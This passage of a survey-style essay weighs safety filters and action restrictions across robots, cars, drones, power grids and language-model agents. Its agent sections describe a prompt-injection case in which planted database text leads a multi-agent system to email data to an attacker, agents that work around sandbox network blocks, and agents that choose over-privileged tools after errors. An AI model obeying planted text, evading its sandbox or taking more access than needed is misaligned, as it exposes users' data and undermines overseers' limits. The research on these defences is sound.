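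The full version of the fallback accelerated for half a second and then braked to rest. One limited version could accelerate only in the positive x and y directions, and the other only in the negative ones. Jung and colleagues compared two systems with 50 runs of each version. RAIL, an existing method, makes a plan and then checks it. Their own method, JM2D, generates the plan and the fallback manoeuvre together and favours compatible pairs. In the table, safe success means reaching the target without a collision, and interventions are the share of time steps in which the filter overrode the planner.

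| Fallback | RAIL: safe success | RAIL: interventions | JM2D: safe success | JM2D: interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 90% | 52% | 94% | 24% |
| Positive directions only | 62% | 61% | 76% | 40% |
| Negative directions only | 60% | 72% | 88% | 47% |

RAIL lost about a third of its successes, far more than chance would explain in 50 runs. JM2D's drop from 94 to 88 percent could easily be chance, though its drop to 76 percent probably isn't. Neither system collided with a wall in the main experiment, which used the full fallback, so the lost successes were probably runs in which the robot never reached the target, rather than crashes. If so, the missing recovery actions lowered the success rate by causing false blocks, so that the robot spent more time under the filter's control and less time making progress. JM2D's better results suggest that a planner can avoid some of this by accounting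 for the limits of its fallback.

Goodall's experiments show that a good fallback can give an agent more freedom. The designer supplies a simple controller and a region in which that controller is known to keep the system safe. Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took the action once and the controller then took over. The shield allows the action if the predicted path avoids every hazard and returns to the safe region within a set number of steps, so the agent can leave the region temporarily. The predictions come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction a margin of error, which is wider where data are scarce.

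Across ten simulated tasks, each run five times, the shielded agents had some safety violations early in training but none after the model became accurate. A method that only penalised unsafe behaviour was less safe but sometimes earned more reward. On one obstacle course, it scored 34.2 compared with the shielded agent's 22.9, but its measured probability of staying safe was zero.

Goodall's hardest task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns points for staying upright and for moving forward. The fallback could only balance the robot near a fixed posture, and was certain to work only within a small region. The shield overrode the agent at every step. The robot never fell and its behavior was highly predictable, but it scored exactly 1,000, the full bonus for staying upright, so it evidently balanced on the spot without moving forward.

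Designers could avoid this by letting the fallback improve. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains two policies at once, one to earn rewards and the other purely to avoid danger. The cautious policy serves as the fallback, and the shield allows an action if that policy could take over afterwards with an acceptably low risk. As the cautious policy gets better at recovering, the shield allows more actions under the same risk limit.

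Goodall and Belardinelli compared RECREG with ProbShield, an earlier method that divides a total allowance of risk among the states an action might lead to. Both methods were given the probabilities in full. RECREG earned more reward in all four environments, for example 26.3 against 19.0 in a grid world with bombs. Each method fell slightly below the required safety level in one environment. RECREG reached 95.1 percent where 96 was required, and ProbShield reached 98.5 percent where 99 was required. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute these gaps to sampling error.

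Another experiment used a version of RECREG on the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers before its oxygen runs out. RECREG earned more reward than the other methods and rarely broke the safety rules. Under one set of rules, though, an agent with no safety mechanism also committed few violations, because playing well mostly meant following those rules. Restrictions add little when a capable agent would already behave safely in order to earn reward.

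### Unfamiliar surroundings

In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) tested a four-legged robot under distribution shift (conditions that differ from those in training), using obstacle arrangements it had not encountered before. Their filter checks whether the robot could begin stopping now and come to rest without a collision. It tests 120 laser readings at each of 20 future moments, or 2,400 conditions, and then makes the smallest correction to the robot's command that satisfies them all.

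In unfamiliar simulated environments, SAFTER's success rate was up to 42.4 percentage points higher than one recent method's and up to 61.4 points higher than another's. The robot succeeded in 73.3 percent of attempts on one real course and 76.7 percent on the other. In training, SAFTER reached 90 percent success with 30.6 percent less experience than an unfiltered agent and about 35 percent less than agents whose filters checked only the present moment. By those figures, checking only the present made learning slightly slower than using no filter.

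However, SAFTER's filter, like the brake-only shield for the car, blocks any command that would leave the robot unable to stop in time, even when the robot could easily move aside instead. In new surroundings, the filter also depends on the lasers detecting whatever is dangerous.

Filters that learn from camera images have a more basic problem, which is that they can misjudge situations missing from their training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies filters that rely on a world model, a program that learns from recordings to predict what the robot will see next. In its simplest example, a simulated car has to avoid a grey circle and a purple rectangle, but the recordings never show a car entering the rectangle. When the world model predicts such a drive, it wrongly shows the car jumping out of the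 rectangle to a safe place, so the filter confidently rates the drive as safe and fails to block it.

Seo and colleagues responded by training several predictors and measuring how much they disagree. Where disagreement exceeds a threshold, the filter treats the predicted situation as a failure, like a crash. The method then recomputes the safe set and the fallback, so the robot steers away from unfamiliar situations well before it reaches them. The team tested it on three camera-based tasks, including a game of Jenga in which a robot arm removes blocks from a tower. The filter detected potential danger in advance and proposed safe actions of kinds that the training data covered.

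Seo and colleagues set the threshold to guarantee that the filter classifies a chosen share of familiar situations as familiar. They had no examples of truly unfamiliar situations to calibrate with, so there is no guarantee of how many of those the filter will detect.

Avoiding the unfamiliar is sensible when the robot has a familiar alternative, but much less helpful in a novel emergency, where every option may be unfamiliar and the only way out may be an action the robot has never tried. Goodall's shield and the robust shields have the same tendency. In Goodall's, the margins of error widen where data are scarce, so fewer actions pass the check. All of these designs restrict the agent more when less is known, which protects it from its own mistakes but makes an unconventional recovery less likely.

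### Surprises that the experimenters chose

The experiments with the maze, the laser-guided robot and the purple rectangle each involved a different kind of surprise. In the maze, the thickened walls were new to the planner but not to the filter. SAFTER's obstacles were in new places, but they were solid objects that a laser could detect. The purple rectangle comes closest to a novel emergency, because the filter had no data about it. Even there, Seo and colleagues knew which hazard was missing from the recordings and could check whether the car avoided it.

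None of these agents had to invent a new way of moving, as robots that learn new gaits do. No experiment put an unshielded agent in an emergency where the only escape was an action the shield would have blocked, then counted how often the agent found it. Jung and colleagues came closest by deliberately removing recovery actions, but they did so in a maze whose dangers were already specified in the filter. The experiments therefore provide good estimates of how much reward the agent loses and how much harm a shield prevents when its designers understand the dangers, but almost no estimate of how often improvisation would succeed against dangers the designers do not understand. A fairer test would have one team build the shield and another team, working separately, invent the emergencies.

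### Dependence on the shield

An agent that trains behind a shield may never learn to act safely without it. If the shield masks actions, the agent never takes a blocked action and so never experiences the result. If the shield replaces dangerous actions with safe ones, the agent may propose a dangerous action and still receive the reward for the safe one.

Goodall measured how much the learned policy depended on its shield by running it unshielded after each update, purely as a test. By the end of training, the shielded system no longer had any violations, but the policy was still unsafe by itself, even though the agent had practised without a shield inside the learned model, where any run that became unsafe ended and earned no further reward. Jung and colleagues' maze experiment also suggests dependence, because RAIL's filter, with the full fallback, was in control for about half of the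 time steps.

Goodall and Belardinelli explain that if the shield's corrections count as part of the environment, an agent has no reason to stop proposing unsafe actions that seem to bring high rewards. They therefore record a value of zero for every action that the shield rejects. They prove that, when rewards are never negative, the agent then settles on the best policy that the shield permits. However, the agent also learns a value of zero for actions that the shield blocks by mistake, so it learns to ignore them even when one is the way out of an emergency.

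In SAFTER, the training procedure calculates exactly how the filter altered each command and adjusts the policy accordingly. When Cinun and Hu replaced that calculation with a crude approximation, the success rate in a strongly altered environment fell from 61.4 to 6.2 percent. It appears that how an agent learns from its filter can matter a great deal. But the filter stays on after training, so these figures do not show that the robot would be safe without it.

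Dependence on the shield weakens the case for lifting a restriction in an emergency. The break-even rule treats the agent's chance of improvising successfully, s, as a fixed number, but a shield that keeps the agent out of dangerous states during training also keeps it from practising how to escape them. An operator who switched off the shield in an emergency would then hand control to a policy with little or no experience of emergencies. To keep that option, designers would need to train the agent for it separately, with the shield off and in a simulator, where a failed escape does no harm.

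## Experiments with machines that recover in unfamiliar ways

An agent that trains behind a shield gets little practice at escaping from danger. Other researchers have trained machines to escape, or worked out escapes for them, and then tested them by removing a leg, stopping a rotor or starting a skid. These experiments come closer than the shield experiments to measuring s, the chance that an unconventional recovery succeeds.

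### A robot that loses a leg

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues damaged a six-legged robot, which made its standard gait almost useless. Robots at the time usually diagnosed a fault and then followed a plan for it. This approach failed if the diagnosis was wrong or nobody had written a suitable plan.

The researchers instead collected a large set of gaits in advance. The robot's gait depended on 36 settings with 21 possible values each, which makes more than 10⁴⁷ combinations. They sorted gaits by how much of the time each leg touched the ground, with five levels per leg, or 15,625 kinds. A program began with random gaits, made random changes to copies of them, and kept a new gait only if it was the fastest so far of its kind. After 40 million simulated trials, which took about two weeks on a 16-core computer, the collection held about 13,000 gaits.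 The simulated robot was undamaged throughout, so none of the gaits was developed for a particular injury.

After being damaged, the real robot tried the gait with the highest predicted speed and measured its actual speed. It then revised its predictions for that gait and similar ones, so a single failure could rule out a whole family of gaits. It stopped searching once a tested gait reached 90 percent of the highest speed still predicted for any gait in the map.

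Across four kinds of damage, recovery took a median of 66 seconds and eight trials. With one leg missing, the robot walked at 0.21 metres per second, compared with 0.04 for the standard gait. That is nearly as fast as an undamaged robot using the standard gait (0.24). With two legs missing, the robot walked at 0.17.

In simulation, the map of gaits contributed more to the robot's recovery than how the robot searched it. After 17 trials with one leg missing, the full method reached 0.26 metres per second, and picking gaits from the map at random reached 0.21. A sophisticated search of all possible settings, without the map, reached 0.04 and found no gait that worked.

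The map gave the robot far more freedom than one standard gait, but it was still a fixed list that left out nearly all possible gaits. In a second experiment, a damaged jointed arm had to drop a ball into a bin. It reached the bin in every run under 12 of 14 kinds of damage, but in only 60 and 80 percent of runs under the other two, because the positions it needed were outside the map.

### Later tests of damaged robots

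Outside a laboratory, a bad trial can leave a robot tilted or off course at the start of the next one. Kim (2026) studied this problem in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, using a simulated six-legged robot that was never reset between trials. The robot chose among 24 gaits using cautious predictions of how well each would perform over repeated use.

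In 108 tests with severed legs, broken legs and locked joints, Kim's method resulted in very poor walking 27.8 percentage points less often than a search modelled on the one by Cully and colleagues. Kim did not reproduce their method exactly. Walking scores were still low after legs were severed or broken.

Kim also included a robot that kept its old gait. The new method ended in very poor walking 17.6 points less often than that robot. Together, the two figures imply that the older style of search ended in very poor walking about 10 points more often than not adapting at all. Some of that gap could be chance, but it suggests that experimenting can leave a damaged robot worse off when every failed trial affects the next. Kim's robot was also prepared more specifically, because its predictions came from simulations of the same three types of damage on other legs.

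A robot with a varied set of skills does not always recover best from damage. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025), a robot that had built up its own set of skills coped with damaged upper-leg joints better than two rivals did. After whole-leg failures, a rival method that kept only near-optimal skills did better.

Some researchers are trying to do without a repertoire. *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025) presents an algorithm that needs no training and finds a new gait after one or more legs partly or completely fail. *Nine Trials to Recover* (2026) provides a demanding benchmark for this approach. An unfamiliar soft-bodied robot has nine trials to recover from a new fault, and its old gait is the fallback.

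### Cars that slide on purpose

Most modern cars have electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop the car from sliding sideways. In *Enhanced Active Safety Through Integrated Autonomous Drifting and Direct Yaw Moment Control*, Stano, Tavernini and colleagues (2024) argue that its limits on sliding keep a car manageable for an average driver but are too conservative for an automated one. In an emergency, their system relaxes those limits and lets the controller slide the car deliberately, or drift, if that helps it follow a tight path. They simulated a car about to hit another at a junction and reported significant safety improvements over a conventional controller with the usual limits.

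Sharma, Goh and Djeumou (2026), in *Reference-Free, Long-Horizon Trajectory Optimization for Aggressive Autonomous Driving in Milliseconds*, tested the effect of the limit on tyre slip more directly. Their program plans a path using a mathematical model of the car and its tyres. For a simulated car travelling at 90 km/h towards obstacles, it found a drift that turned the car more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel. Planning took less than 72 milliseconds, in which the car would travel about 1.8 metres. When they restored this limit, the program found no solution.

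Excluding drifting shrinks the safe set in this case, because drifting was the only action that worked. However, the program had to get the car past the obstacles, so the test did not compare drifting with braking to a stop. With an obstacle that was easier to avoid, the same program chose an ordinary swerve.

That choice depends on the time and space available. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) puts the minimum warning at roughly 0.5 to 1.5 seconds for a swerve and 0.3 to 1.0 seconds for a drift. A drift is harder to perform but can get the car through a narrower gap. Permission to drift would therefore matter mainly in the small share of emergencies where a swerve needs more time or room than the car has.

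Lee and Kong (2025), in *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance*, explain that stability control can make a skid less likely but cannot bring a skidding car back under control, because it does not steer. Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026), in *Race to Recovery*, trained a program to race in simulation, where it learned to drift as the fastest way round corners. They then trained it to recover from skids and tested it and several alternatives from 294 starting states. No controller could recover from the most extreme of these states.

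| Controller | Recoveries out of 294 |
|---|---|
| Simple path tracker, steering only | 38 |
| Predictive controller with a simplified tyre model | 43 |
| Program trained only on recovery | 94 |
| Program trained only on racing | 95 |
| Program trained on racing, then recovery | 109 |

Racing alone prepared the program for skids as well as recovery training did. Practising on a wider range of skids did not help the recovery-only program; two versions trained this way managed only 87 and 92 recoveries. The quality of the practice seems to have mattered more than the number of situations it covered.

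On a physical one-tenth-scale car, the program with both kinds of training recovered from the easiest of three skids in all 30 runs, compared with 21 of 30 for the path tracker. From the hardest skid, the program recovered in 15 of 30 runs and the path tracker in none. The path tracker is a weak baseline because it can't change speed. The tests also used a straight track with no obstacles, and the car got its position from external cameras.

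Full-size tests are rarer. Ilie and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which a real vehicle avoided a head-on collision with a drifting U-turn, in conditions where automatic emergency braking and steering would have failed. Planning the path took so much computation that the researchers had to do it in advance.

### Drones that give up their heading

A quadrotor drone has four rotors, two turning clockwise and two counterclockwise, so that their twisting forces cancel out. If one rotor stops, the remaining three cannot keep the drone level and also hold its heading. *Upset Recovery Control for Quadrotors Subjected to a Complete Rotor Failure* (2020) outlines the history of the usual solution, which is to give up control of heading. The drone then spins continuously, but it can still control its height and position. The limit in this case is the ordinary controller's goal of holding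 a heading, which must be dropped for the drone to recover.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments*, flew a real drone with a failed rotor through cluttered rooms and an unfamiliar forest. The drone detected the failure itself, switched to a different way of controlling the remaining rotors, and planned paths it could still fly. Fast spinning and vibration make a drone's map and position estimate much less accurate, so the drone had plates on its landing gear that slowed the spin enough for its laser scanner to map the surroundings.

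In *Quasi-Static Fault-Tolerant Feedback Control of a Quadrotor under Rotor Failure*, Al Lawati and Akhtar (2026) proved that, under certain assumptions, their controller keeps a drone on its planned path if it loses a rotor while on that path. They also tested the controller in simulation. Engineers have now analysed the resulting spinning flight so thoroughly that a rotor failure is no longer a novel emergency for a drone with such a controller, even though the spinning looks improvised.

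### Short action lists for power grids

Power-grid researchers, by contrast, have mostly shortened the list of actions their programs can choose from. In the contest series Learning to Run a Power Network, programs try to keep a simulated grid running when lines overload or fail. They do much of this by changing how lines, generators and customers connect inside substations, and the number of possible arrangements is enormous.

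*PowRL* (2022) describes a program that started with nearly 70,000 possible actions, a number its designers considered impractical. They ran extensive simulations and kept the 240 actions that seemed to have the most impact. They left out changes to power generation because these are expensive and because cheaper switching had dealt well with several kinds of failure. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) reports a reduction from 248 arrangements to 112 on a smaller network.

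The main reasons for shortening the action list are learning and speed. A learning program needs to try an action many times to learn its value, so a shorter list leaves more trials for each action. Many programs also simulate an action before taking it, and simulating every action on a large network takes too much computing power. Checking all 240 actions would take almost 300 times fewer simulations than checking all 70,000. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) includes shorter action lists among the techniques that make learning and deployment manageable in successful entries.

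How the action space is reduced matters in emergencies. The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes several methods. One removes only actions that duplicate others by symmetry, which should not limit what the system can do. Another, greedy reduction, keeps the actions that performed best in a brute-force search. This could discard an action that is mediocre in most situations but essential in a rare one.

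The map of gaits avoided this problem because it kept the best gait of each kind, including kinds that were slow on a healthy robot. When the robot lost its middle left leg, the gaits that still worked well included some that had hardly used it. A grid designer could similarly keep the best action for each part of the network, including actions that rarely seem useful.

A direct test would be to train one program with a short list of allowed actions and another with a long one, then cut power lines that neither had seen fail. It is unclear whether anyone has done this, so good contest results with short lists don't show whether the missing actions would matter in a novel emergency.

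### Prepared and invented recoveries

The successful recoveries differ in how much the machine had to work out for itself.

| Machine | Prepared beforehand | Worked out during the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Six-legged robot (Cully and colleagues) | About 13,000 gaits | Which gait suited the injury |
| Skidding car (Ilie and colleagues) | A policy trained in simulation | The response to each moment of the skid |
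| Car avoiding obstacles (Sharma and colleagues) | A model of the car and a planning program | The whole path |
| Drone with a failed rotor (Zhou and colleagues) | A controller for rotor failures | Which rotor had failed, and a path around obstacles |

In all but two of these cases, the machine used a skill or a set of options that people had developed before anything went wrong. The training-free gait algorithm is a partial exception, because it finds the new gait only after the damage. The car that planned its own drift comes closest to invention, since nobody had given it that path. But its program could find the path only because its model included how tyres behave when they slide, and the plan might fail if the road were icier than in the model.

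These results support letting a machine use actions that it has practised or that engineers have checked, even if its normal rules exclude them. They give much less support to letting it try anything. In the break-even rule, s was high enough to be useful when the machine was prepared, but close to zero when the six-legged robot searched without its map.

Failed attempts also did little harm in these experiments. The six-legged robot lost about eight seconds on a bad gait and could then try another. Repeated failure could still cause damage, even in the laboratory. When Cully and colleagues tested the arm without a map, they first checked each posture in simulation, because hundreds of self-collisions could have worn out its gears. A drone that loses all lift at a height of 1 metre hits the ground in less than half a second, so it has no time for eight trials. A car on a public road has one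 attempt and may hit somebody, so F, the extra damage from a failed attempt, is much larger than on a test track.

The damage and skid experiments also began after the emergency had started, so they provide little evidence about h, the chance of a harmful off-list action on an ordinary day. One such action would be a car drifting into the next lane because it mistook a plastic bag for a crate.

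## Experiments that block language-model agents' actions

Most experiments with language-model agents involve ordinary work, such as answering email or installing software. They therefore help estimate the losses a restriction causes and prevents when there is no emergency, which is the part of the break-even rule that the damage and skid experiments did not address. They are also cheap to repeat, because a failure damages only a simulated inbox or a disposable computer.

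A language model only produces text. To act, it needs tools, which are functions that a separate program runs for it. The program gives the model a list of tools, describing each one and the arguments it takes. The model replies with a structured request, such as a call to an email tool with a recipient and a message. The program runs the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads before its next step. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that a system should check authorisation at every call. A password or key granted at the start of a task shows that the agent may use a service, but not that the user wanted a particular use of it.

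### Where a permission policy applies

The tool list is the earliest place to apply a policy. An agent that only has to summarise an email does not need tools for sending, forwarding or deleting messages. Iyer and Babu (2026) point out in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* that if those tools are listed while the agent reads a stranger's email, safety depends on the model refusing any instructions in the email. If the tools are not listed, the model cannot call them, provided that the surrounding program rejects calls to unlisted tools. Withholding tools does not help when an agent needs a tool but uses it badly, for instance by sending the right message to the wrong person.

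Rules about individual calls can catch some of those mistakes because they apply to the arguments as well as the tool. Examples include Brooker's limit on refunds and a rule that lets an agent send messages only to its own user.

A sandbox restricts an agent's actions through the operating system and the network, at a level below the agent's tools. It matters most for coding agents because they usually have a command line, a single tool that can run almost any program, including one the agent has just written.

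Agents that operate a screen by clicking and typing are harder to restrict, since the same click can open a message or pay a bill. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for browser agents that checks the requests the browser sends to websites rather than the clicks, because the requests show much more clearly what the agent is doing.

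### The case for limits outside the agent

Brooker wants the limits outside the agent because controls inside it, such as careful prompts, try to constrain what the agent can think, which reduces flexibility and is hard to guarantee. A layer outside the agent can restrict its effects without constraining its reasoning. In the design he describes, which is his employer's product, the agent runs in a sealed environment connected to the outside only through a gateway. The gateway holds the tools and checks each call, so even if a deceptive message changes what the agent attempts, the gateway still blocks any call it doesn't permit.

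Christodorescu and colleagues argue that a model that correctly refuses a forbidden action 99 percent of the time may be good enough against accidents but not against an attacker, who can keep trying. With 300 independent attempts, the attacker would have a 95 percent chance of getting at least one past the model. Traditional security therefore relies on components that behave the same way every time, and nobody can prove that a language model will.

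They also explain why the outer layer is hard to build. A phone app does a fixed job, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent's job depends on what the user asks for. If a user asks it to comment on issue 745 in a software project, least privilege means access to only that page and its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the right permissions change. By that point, the agent has also read text written by strangers, which could mislead any program that works out the new permissions from the conversation. If that program sets the wrong permissions, a deterministic check will still enforce them.

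### Boundary-Bench

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how much work agents lose when an organisation enforces its usual security rules. Their system, Boundary-Bench, uses the 89 tasks of an existing test called Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which agents work at a command line to do jobs such as compiling a program or setting up a web server. The team ran every task under three policies:

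- The open policy gives the agent administrator rights, full internet access and permission to write to any file.
- The middle policy removes only the administrator rights.
- The strictest policy also makes the file system read-only outside a small working area, locks down privileges further, and limits internet access to a fixed list of 205 domains that developers commonly use.

The operating system enforced the limits, and nobody told the agents about them. A blocked agent saw only an ordinary error message.

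The team tested 12 agents, each a model paired with the program that runs it, such as GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. Each agent attempted each task three times under each policy, for 9,612 runs in all. Under the strictest policy, all 12 completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate, 7.1 percentage points, but the largest rise in cost per task, 167 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop in success rate, 18.3 points, and GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest rise in cost, 16 percent. Three attempts per task are too few to rank the agents reliably, but a drop in all 12 is unlikely to be due to chance.

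Some of the loss was unavoidable. Terminal-Bench comes with a reference solution for each task, and Davidovich and colleagues replayed these under the strictest policy. The reference solutions still worked for 50 tasks. They failed for another 32, but the researchers wrote different solutions that complied with the policy. The policy ruled out the remaining seven tasks. Six require the agent to write to a place the policy makes read-only, and the seventh needs a file from a website that is not on the list. Without those seven tasks, the agents' losses ranged from 2.4 to 13.5 points.

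About five-sixths of the remaining loss came from the 32 tasks that needed another route.

| Tasks | Success, open policy | Success, strictest policy | Cost, strictest policy relative to open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 whose reference solution still worked | 73.8% | 71.8% | 1.14 times |
| 32 that needed another route | 70.3% | 54.5% | 2.59 times |

The 2-point fall in the first row is small enough to be due to chance. The two groups were about equally hard under the open policy, so difficulty does not explain the gap. An organisation could apply this result before deploying any agent by running known solutions to typical tasks under its own policy to see which ones fail.

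Across the 82 solvable tasks, the success rate was 72.5 percent under the open policy, 66.9 percent without administrator rights and 65.1 percent under the strictest policy. Removing administrator rights therefore accounted for about three quarters of the loss, and the extra limits on files, network and privileges accounted for the rest. The order in which the team added the limits may have affected that split.

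### Why blocked agents ran out of time

The agents rarely gave up when they hit a limit. On the 82 solvable tasks, the share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4 to 2.7 percent. The share that ran out of time rose from 12.0 to 16.4 percent, and the share that finished with a wrong solution rose from 12.8 to 15.5 percent.

Davidovich and colleagues ran one agent 100 times on each of two tasks under the strictest policy, then read all 200 records to find out where the time and money went. In almost every case, the extra cost came from building a workaround, such as compiling a set of tools from source code when the agent could not install them normally. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks. The success rate held at 84 percent on one task but fell from 90 to 29 percent on the other.

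Agents also repeated requests that had no chance of succeeding. In runs where agents ran into the network limit, the system refused an average of 10.5 requests. A bare error looks much the same whether a website is briefly down or permanently forbidden, so some of this repetition was probably reasonable. Telling the agents about the policy in advance might have saved time, but the experiment did not test that.

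In one statistics task, the agents needed a software package whose main source was blocked in 31 of 36 runs. They tried one site after another until they found an allowed one that carried it, and they calculated the right estimates in 34 of the 36 runs. But each agent installed the package where only its own script could find it, so all 36 runs failed the official check. Under the open policy, 89 percent of runs had passed.

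Boundary-Bench mostly measures the value of harmless actions that a restriction blocks on ordinary days, which the simple form of the break-even rule leaves out. Davidovich and colleagues acknowledge that it does not measure whether the limits prevented any harm. It also does not include emergencies. A failed task in the test only lowers the score, but an agent that needs several times the usual effort to find a permitted route could act too late when minutes matter. All the evidence comes from one set of tasks, and Accomplish AI, the company where all four authors work, funded the tests.

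### Resistance to hijacking

Researchers studying the benefits of limiting agents' actions have most often measured protection against indirect prompt injection. In such an attack, someone hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows them as if its user had written them.

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, prevents this by separating planning from the processing of untrusted text. One language model receives only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps to take. A second model processes the untrusted text and can summarise it or extract facts, but cannot call tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can check each tool call against security rules. Planted text may affect which of the planned branches the program follows, but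 it cannot add a step.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found a gap in this protection when several agents work together. They asked a team of three agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack, and planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The agent that read the database correctly treated this text as data. The coordinating agent then pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treats the coordinator's requests as trusted instructions. The messaging agent therefore planned both a Slack message to the colleague and an email to the attacker. Their improved version, multi-CaMeL, passes data between agents through a separate channel that the planning model cannot read.

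Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models with 949 attacks each. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when each agent used it separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. Almost all of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without protection, 36.1 percent of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and 24.6 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 1.5 percent against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. They caution against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because attackers who adapt their methods have had some success against every leading model in a large public test.

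On 112 maintenance tasks for industrial equipment, ordinary CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by about 3 points more on average. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only filter text or adjust the prompt. Davidovich and colleagues cite CaMeL's original evaluation, in which it used 2.8 times as many tokens, the fragments of text by which companies usually charge.

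Most of the failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before it had seen any data. Sometimes a tool's result revealed that the plan needed another step, which an ordinary agent would have taken. In other cases, a subordinate agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned something similar, and the plan continued with the wrong data because nobody had written a check for it. This weakness makes fixed plans worrying in a novel emergency, and here it appeared in routine work.

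If one task in 1,000 contains planted text, CaMeL would prevent about 0.13 hijackings and lose about 216 completed tasks per 1,000 tasks. Its protection is therefore worthwhile if one hijacking does at least as much harm as roughly 1,700 failed tasks, or about 18,000 for the two strongest models. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because they combine success rates and attack rates from different tests. Hijacking an agent that can transfer money or see medical records might well do enough harm to meet the lower threshold. CaMeL would not be worthwhile for an agent that books meeting rooms unless attacks were far more common.

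### A cheaper limit on tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts individual tool calls and appears to have much smaller drawbacks. A language model writes a set of rules for each task, based on the user's request. A fixed procedure then checks every call against the rules and blocks any that no rule allows. For example, an agent asked to summarise a user's email and post the result to Slack gets permission to read recent messages and to write to that user's own Slack account. If an email contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the agent may try to obey, but it has no permission to send email. It then receives an error explaining the refusal and can carry on with the real task.

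Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo, a widely used test of planted instructions, and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on another test, ASB. Shi and colleagues report that the agents still completed about as many tasks as before. Users can approve requests to widen the rules during a task, and the main tests assumed a careless user who approved every request. When a careful person reviewed the rules and each request on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded.

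The attacks that still worked on ASB mostly used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones, so the model that wrote the rules allowed them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly criticizes Progent's guarantee for depending on correct and complete rules. It also notes that Progent checks only tool calls, so planted text can still distort what the agent tells its user.

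CaMeL's and Progent's results are not directly comparable, because Shi and colleagues used different tasks and ran most of their tests with GPT-4o, an older model. Still, the difference in how much the two systems reduce the agent's usefulness is what one would expect from their designs. Progent lets the agent read a result and then decide what to do, as long as the next call is within the rules, whereas CaMeL requires the plan first. That freedom also makes Progent's protection weaker in principle, because planted text can still steer the agent towards any call that the rules allow.

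### Agents that choose more power than they need

A permission policy leaves the agent to choose among the tools it allows, and agents often choose badly. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built 544 simulated scenarios to measure this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six tools, any of which can complete it. Three are standard tools, and three have more power than the task requires. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. It can use the personnel system's normal form or edit the database directly, which skips the usual checks.

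Each standard tool fails on the first call with a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance, and works on the second. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all three standard ones. Six of 11 models did so in more than 30 percent of scenarios. Rates ranged from 64.9 percent for Qwen3-8B, a small model, to less than 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

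GPT-5.2 chose powerful tools much more often after standard tools failed. It chose one immediately in 5 scenarios, after one standard tool had failed in 13, and after two had failed in 35. Designers should worry most about this pattern, because an agent that has run into errors is also more likely to do damage when it improvises.

General safety training did not fix the problem of over-privileged tool choices. Yang and colleagues trained two small models with an existing method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. Both became much better at refusing, but the rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8 to 62.5 percent in one and rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent in the other. Rewarding models for finishing with standard tools and penalising them for using powerful ones too early worked better. This training reduced Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9 to 27.0 percent with little effect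 on its general ability.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tried a cheaper remedy on eight models. They added a label to each tool's description, giving the type of access (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. They also tested an instruction to use the least powerful tool and to retry after an error. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large model, show why it matters what one counts:

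| Help given to the model | Powerful tool used too early | Powerful tool used at any point | Task completed without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

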